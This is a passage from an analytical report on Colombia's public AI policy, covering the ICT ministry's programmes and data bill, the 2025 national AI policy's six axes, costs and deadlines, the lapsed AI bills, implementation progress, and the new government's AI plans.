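Some of the ministry's other figures also call for caution. In the May 2026 list, it claimed 3.4 million "awareness" sessions on AI under its CiberPaz programme. Two months later, in its report on the full term, it described what must be the same 3.4 million as people who had learned about the safe and responsible use of digital technology. A year earlier, it had said the sessions covered online risks, cyberbullying and cybersecurity. Under another programme, Colombia Programa, the ministry trained 7,526 teachers in computational thinking in 2024 and reported that they had passed it on to about 756,579 students. That is almost exactly 100 students per teacher, so the student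 figure looks like an estimate.

### The data bill

The House of Representatives had approved the ICT ministry's data bill in its first debate by 13 August 2024. An ordinary bill in Colombia needs four debates, two in each chamber. Lizcano stressed the bill's importance again in Congress two weeks later. What happened to it after that is unclear, but it had probably not become law by May 2026. The ministry's list of achievements from that month includes a decree on building telecoms networks and the participation of 805 public bodies in its open data work, but no data law.

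Lizcano should have discussed the idea behind the bill more fully. At the banking conference, he said the ministry would work with the banks' association and the financial regulator towards a repository of all the data on Colombians that such bodies manage, which would be used to create AI. Personal bank records are much more sensitive than government data on rainfall or road traffic, and Colombia One's report doesn't say whether people would have to consent or whether anyone would remove their names first.

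### Criticism from industry

The Colombian Chamber of Informatics and Telecommunications, which represents large technology companies, was among the ministry's critics. López Ardila, Lesmes and Díaz (2025) concluded in a report for the chamber, *Estado de la Ciberseguridad y la Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia*, that Colombia was falling behind even other Latin American countries and needed to carry out its digital policies faster. They didn't criticise the AI centres, which they said the ministry was still developing, but wanted the government to use them.

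The chamber has an interest in this debate because its members sell technology. It opposes rules that would "unjustifiably" restrict AI, a position close to Lizcano's. Its evidence is still a problem for his hope of turning Colombia into a producer. In a 2024 ranking of digital competitiveness by IMD, a Swiss business school, Colombia came 58th out of 67 countries, while Chile came 42nd. López Ardila and colleagues found that Colombia was particularly weak in internet access and the technological base for AI, with low investment in data centres, cloud services and computing capacity. Lizcano's programme did much more to train people than to give them computing power.

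The ministry doesn't seem to have replied to the chamber directly. In May 2026 it cited a more favourable ranking, the Latin American AI Index, in which Colombia came fourth.

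## The national AI policy and how it was received

The council approved the national AI policy in February 2025, six months later than Olaya had hoped and after Lizcano had left office. The planning department drafted it with the ICT and science ministries, and the three bodies supplied most of what the roadmap lacked. Each of the 106 actions has a lead body and a final year, and the government estimated a cost for each objective. It is much less clear how many of the actions have been carried out.

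### The consultation and the letter

The government consulted people before it published a draft of the policy. The science ministry began regional dialogues on AI in April 2024, and a consultation session on the policy itself took place on 22 May. The planning department published the draft on 6 August, the day of a national AI summit, and gave the public until 15 August to comment.

Nine organisations and Juan David Gutiérrez, one of the 16 experts who had commented on the roadmap, wrote to the planning department that same day to ask for an extension to 28 August. The organisations included Fundación Karisma, the press freedom group FLIP and the Universidad del Rosario's centre for internet and society. The signatories pointed out that the government had had more than seven months to work on the policy since Lizcano announced it in January. Karisma had attended the May session, but the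 signatories described it as a narrow exercise about implementation, with no room for participants' wider concerns. They feared that the rush would cut short the debate on personal data, the state's own use of AI, and human rights.

The signatories complained that they had "less than a working week", which is a slight exaggeration. The draft came out on a Tuesday and the next day was a public holiday, which left six working days including the deadline. They proposed 28 August instead, citing a rule that gives the public 15 calendar days to comment on draft regulations for the president's signature. But 15 calendar days would have ended on 21 August, and 28 August is correct only for 15 working days. Still, nine days is very little time for volunteers and small organisations to agree on comments on a long technical document.

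It is unclear whether the planning department granted the extension, or what the comments changed. The title page of the draft submitted for CONPES listed the planning department, the two ministries and unspecified "other entities". The approved version lists eight bodies, adding the Presidency and the ministries of defence, labour, commerce and education. These additions probably resulted more from six months of negotiation between ministries than from the public's comments. In the final text, CONPES also asked the government to involve civil society, universities and companies in designing and running its system for governing AI. That would meet part of the signatories' complaint, although the draft may already have included this request.

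### From five areas to six axes

The planning department and the ministries organised the policy around six axes, which partly overlap with the roadmap's five areas. CONPES approved the cost estimates below, which cover 2025 to 2030.

| Axis of the policy | Closest area of the roadmap | Actions | Cost (million pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | Ethics and governance | 6 | 634 |
| Data and infrastructure | Data and organisations (data only) | 30 | 284,148 |
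| Research, development and innovation | Education, research and innovation | 6 | 11,160 |
| Skills and digital talent | Education, research and innovation | 14 | 18,522 |
| Risk mitigation | Privacy, cybersecurity and defence (in part) | 21 | 7,759 |
| Use and adoption | Innovative and emerging industries | 29 | 157,050 |
| Total | | 106 | 479,273 |

The words "ethics", "talent", "infrastructure" and "adoption" all appear in the names of the policy's axes, which also cover research and risk. The roadmap has no area for infrastructure, so anyone who sums it up in those four words is probably thinking of the policy. The four-word summary is also misleading about the policy's spending, since infrastructure and adoption account for 92% of the cost, while ethics and governance, which comes first in both documents, gets about 0.1%.

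Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because computers cost more than guidelines. The low figure for talent is harder to explain. It is about a sixteenth of what the ICT ministry assigned to the second phase of its Talento Tech bootcamps, so the government must be paying for most of its training outside the policy.

The total, roughly US$120 million over six years, is the sum of each agency's estimate of what its own actions would cost. The funds are all to come from the national budget and are not new money. The council could only ask the agencies to prioritize these actions when they planned their spending.

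### Main deadlines

About 20 of the 106 actions were due to finish in 2025, and nearly 30 more are due to finish in 2026. The government therefore plans to finish almost half of the actions in the plan by the end of 2026.

The first deadlines mostly concerned institutions. In 2025 the Presidency was to set up the governance system and formalize it in a legal instrument. It was also to issue ethical guidelines or rules for national public bodies that use AI. The science ministry was to create a national advisory council of AI experts, which sounds much like the high-level committee it had invited applications for in January 2024.

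The infrastructure actions run for longer. The science ministry has until 2026 to find a way to speed up construction of very large data centres powered by renewable energy. The ICT ministry has until 2027 to develop a strategy for regional data and computing centres, where people would also learn to build AI. These centres look like successors to the PotencIA centres, with more emphasis on computing. By 2030 the ministry should also have carried out a national strategy for the computing capacity that large AI models need, which Lizcano's programme had done little about.

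The policy omits one of the roadmap's better ideas, ethical audits with a register of the results. Its line of action on checking that organisations follow ethical principles has three actions, none of which sets up an auditor or a register: guidelines for public bodies, recommendations for private ones and a strategy for involving local governments.

### What the policy requires on risk

The risk axis has a fifth of the actions and 1.6% of the money, or about 370 million pesos (less than US$100,000) per action. Most of the actions are correspondingly modest. The table shows the main ones outside ordinary cybersecurity.

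| Subject | What the government has to do | Lead body | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Study how digital technology affects each occupation | Labour ministry | 2025–2026 |
| Jobs | Protect and retrain workers whose tasks AI automates | Labour ministry | 2025–2030 |
| Energy use | Write technical guidelines on limiting AI's environmental impact | Environment ministry | 2026 at the latest |
| Privacy | Publish a yearly report on possible harm from AI | Superintendence of Industry and Commerce | 2026–2030 |
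| Deepfakes and gender-based violence | Inform the authorities and civil society, and work on prevention | Communications regulator | 2025–2027 |
| Mental health | Review the scientific evidence and propose measures | Health ministry | 2025–2027 |
| Security incidents | Set reporting standards for AI incidents in public bodies | ICT ministry | 2025–2028 |
| False information | Help the public to judge what is reliable | Presidency | 2028–2030 |

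The actions on jobs and energy fill two gaps in the roadmap. The privacy report could also be useful, but the superintendence will base it on security incidents that organisations report, so it would miss a system that invades people's privacy while working as its owner intended.

The policy's public awareness campaign on false information doesn't start until 2028, which is hard to defend. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular* describes an investigation, published in September 2026, of a Facebook page that had posted 1,146 videos of AI-generated people since September 2025. The videos had about 384.5 million views. Fifty of them mentioned Abelardo de la Espriella, who became president in August 2026, and all were favourable to his government. The investigator, Camilo Andrés García, didn't find out who ran the page or link it to the campaign or the government.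 Facebook labelled the videos as AI content, but some commenters still thought they showed real events.

None of the 21 actions deals with the loss of control over advanced AI, which the roadmap also did not cover. The closest are the Presidency's guidelines for the safe use of AI in public bodies, due between 2027 and 2030. The policy also has no action on Lizcano's worry about an AI race.

### The AI bills

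A CONPES can't ban anything or impose duties on companies, so the government also needed a law. The science ministry filed an AI bill in May 2025, presumably bill 442, which lapsed around the end of the session in June. Revista Raya describes bill 442 as inspired by the European Union's AI regulation.

In the next session the ministry tried again with bill 043, a merger of more than 13 proposals that the ICT and education ministries supported. It would have sorted AI systems into three groups by the harm they could do:

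- The first group was banned, with few exceptions. It covered systems that manipulate people without their knowledge, systems that score citizens' behaviour, and real-time facial recognition in public spaces. A judge could authorise facial recognition in urgent cases, such as the search for a missing person.
- High-risk systems were allowed under strict supervision. Examples were AI for hiring, awarding state subsidies, predicting whether offenders would reoffend, and police investigations.
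- For everything else, such as customer service chatbots and translation tools, the main duty was to tell people that they were dealing with AI.

The science ministry would have led a new supervisory authority. The rule on facial recognition is a change for the ministry, which had proposed in the roadmap to develop facial recognition to monitor strategic areas. The bill would also have created a national advisory council of experts. Under the national AI policy, the ministry was already supposed to be setting up a council of that name in 2025, so either it hadn't done so or it wanted a firmer legal basis.

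Petro asked Congress in September 2025 to treat bill 043 as urgent, and in December the bill's rapporteurs recommended it to the sixth committees of both chambers (Gaceta del Congreso, *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley*, 2025). Congress never voted on it, and it lapsed on 19 June 2026, probably because a Colombian bill carries over into a second session only if it has passed its first debate. Revista Raya instead attributes the lapse to a rule that a bill must pass within two annual sessions, but bill 043 had been before Congress for only one.

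The technology industry's trade body had wanted Congress to drop the bill. It argued that 91.8% of Colombian companies were small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those used AI, according to *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* (Lozano, 2026). This is a fair argument against burdening small firms with paperwork, but a poor one against the bill as a whole. A small firm with a chatbot would mostly have had to disclose it, and the strictest rules were for uses such as policing and state subsidies. A small firm that used AI to choose its staff would have had a better case for complaint.

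New bills followed almost immediately. A lawyer at the firm Garrigues told Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) that Bill 025 of 2026 largely repeats the text that had just lapsed, with changes to the principles on local knowledge and free competition. Another lawyer, Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, did not expect the new government to support it in its present form, because it could harm the sector. Lozano counted two bills in October, one in each chamber, and complained that both dealt with risk and discrimination but not with people who lose their jobs to AI. The national AI policy does cover those people, but only through the labour ministry's retraining strategy, which nobody has a legal right to.

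Congress has also been slow to pass related laws. In Semana's *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política* (2026), the columnist Harold Castilla Devoz counted ten AI bills in the 2024–2025 session, one of which passed. He also wrote that a reform of the data protection law had failed and that the state data bill, presumably the one Lizcano promoted, had stalled in the third of its four debates.

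### How much the government has carried out

Agencies have to report on their actions every six months, starting in June 2025, and CONPES asked the planning department to compile and publish the results. The number of reports is eight in the text but twelve in the timetable beside it. The timetable must be right, since two reports a year until December 2030 makes twelve.

Three of the twelve reporting dates had passed by August 2026, when Castilla wrote in Semana that there was still no public progress report. His opinion column argued that Colombia had documents in place of a policy, so he had little reason to look for small successes. But if he is right about the missing report, the planning department has not done one of the easiest things the council asked of it. Castilla also noted that the science ministry's budget had fallen from about 267,000 million pesos in 2025 to just over 120,000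 million in the proposed budget for 2026. Losing more than half of its money would have made it hard for the ministry to prioritize its AI actions.

Outside assessments don't settle the question. The UN Development Programme's assessment dates from November 2024, three months before the council approved the policy. UNESCO's assessment, from October 2025, uses a long set of questions about laws, society, education and research, the economy and infrastructure, which the organisation applies in many countries. It tests how prepared a country is to govern AI ethically, and a country can do well or badly for reasons unrelated to the 106 actions. *Regulación adaptativa de la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Correcha Ángel and Morales Rueda, 2026) analyses the country's regulation using the OECD's AI principles. Comparing rules with principles is a good way to find subjects the rules have missed,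 but not to check whether an agency has met its deadlines.

The regional rankings are also weak evidence of the policy's effect. *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región* (Salazar Gaitán, 2026) reports that Colombia stayed fourth of 20 countries in the 2026 index of AI adoption and gained one point on the previous year. A rise that small could easily have happened without any policy.

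There are a few signs of progress on individual actions. The planning department was supposed to organise a network for public-sector data analysts during 2025. In a sheet about the policy, the state's public administration school, ESAP (2026), describes Renadia, a planning department initiative that shares projects and experience between public bodies and offers training. Renadia is very probably that network, or an older one that the department is using for the purpose.

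### The new government

In his first speech as president, De la Espriella promised to prioritize education in AI, programming and robotics. He wanted young Colombians to create technology and not just consume other people's. Lizcano had urged almost exactly the same on the region two years earlier. Castilla agreed with the aim but pointed out in Semana that the speech contained no figures, targets or budget.

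On 2 September, the new ICT minister, Alexandra Falla, announced five pillars for a "technological miracle" and called cybersecurity a "matter of state" (Gómez Goyeneche, *Estos son los cinco pilares que anunció MinTic*, 2026). Later that month, her ministry called for faster adoption of AI (GDA, *MinTIC pide acelerar adopción de la IA*, 2026).

President De la Espriella made his most important AI announcement on 18 September, after meeting David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nu, for more than three hours. ABC Color's *De la Espriella nombra al CEO de Nu como su asesor* (2026) reports that he appointed Vélez as his main adviser on AI, without pay, to help make Colombia the first "AI-native" country in Latin America. He told reporters that he wanted a smaller and more efficient state, better-targeted social programmes and an education system that prepared young people for AI. Vélez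 and his team were to present a project to turn these goals into "state policy".

Colombia has a state policy on AI, at least on paper, that runs until 2030. De la Espriella didn't mention it in the remarks quoted by Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026), but he doesn't seem to have repealed it. His priorities overlap most with the policy's axis on use and adoption, and least with its axis on risk.

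The best evidence that officials are still working on the policy comes from the procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente. CONPES gave it until 2026 to publish legal guidelines for public bodies that buy technology containing AI. In July 2026, shortly before the change of government, the agency cited the policy in its study of such purchases, *Diagnostico sobre la Contratacion Publica de Soluciones Tecnologicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). A draft guide followed in November.

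However, the guide may not be the one the council asked for. According to El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026), its purpose is to bring AI into the contracting process, and Pulzo's *Colombia propone guía para regular el uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026) adds that people would supervise how AI is used. An official who uses AI to compare bids needs different rules from one who is buying an AI system for a hospital. If the guide doesn't also cover purchases of AI systems, the agency still has to write the guidelines that the policy requires, which are due by the end of December.
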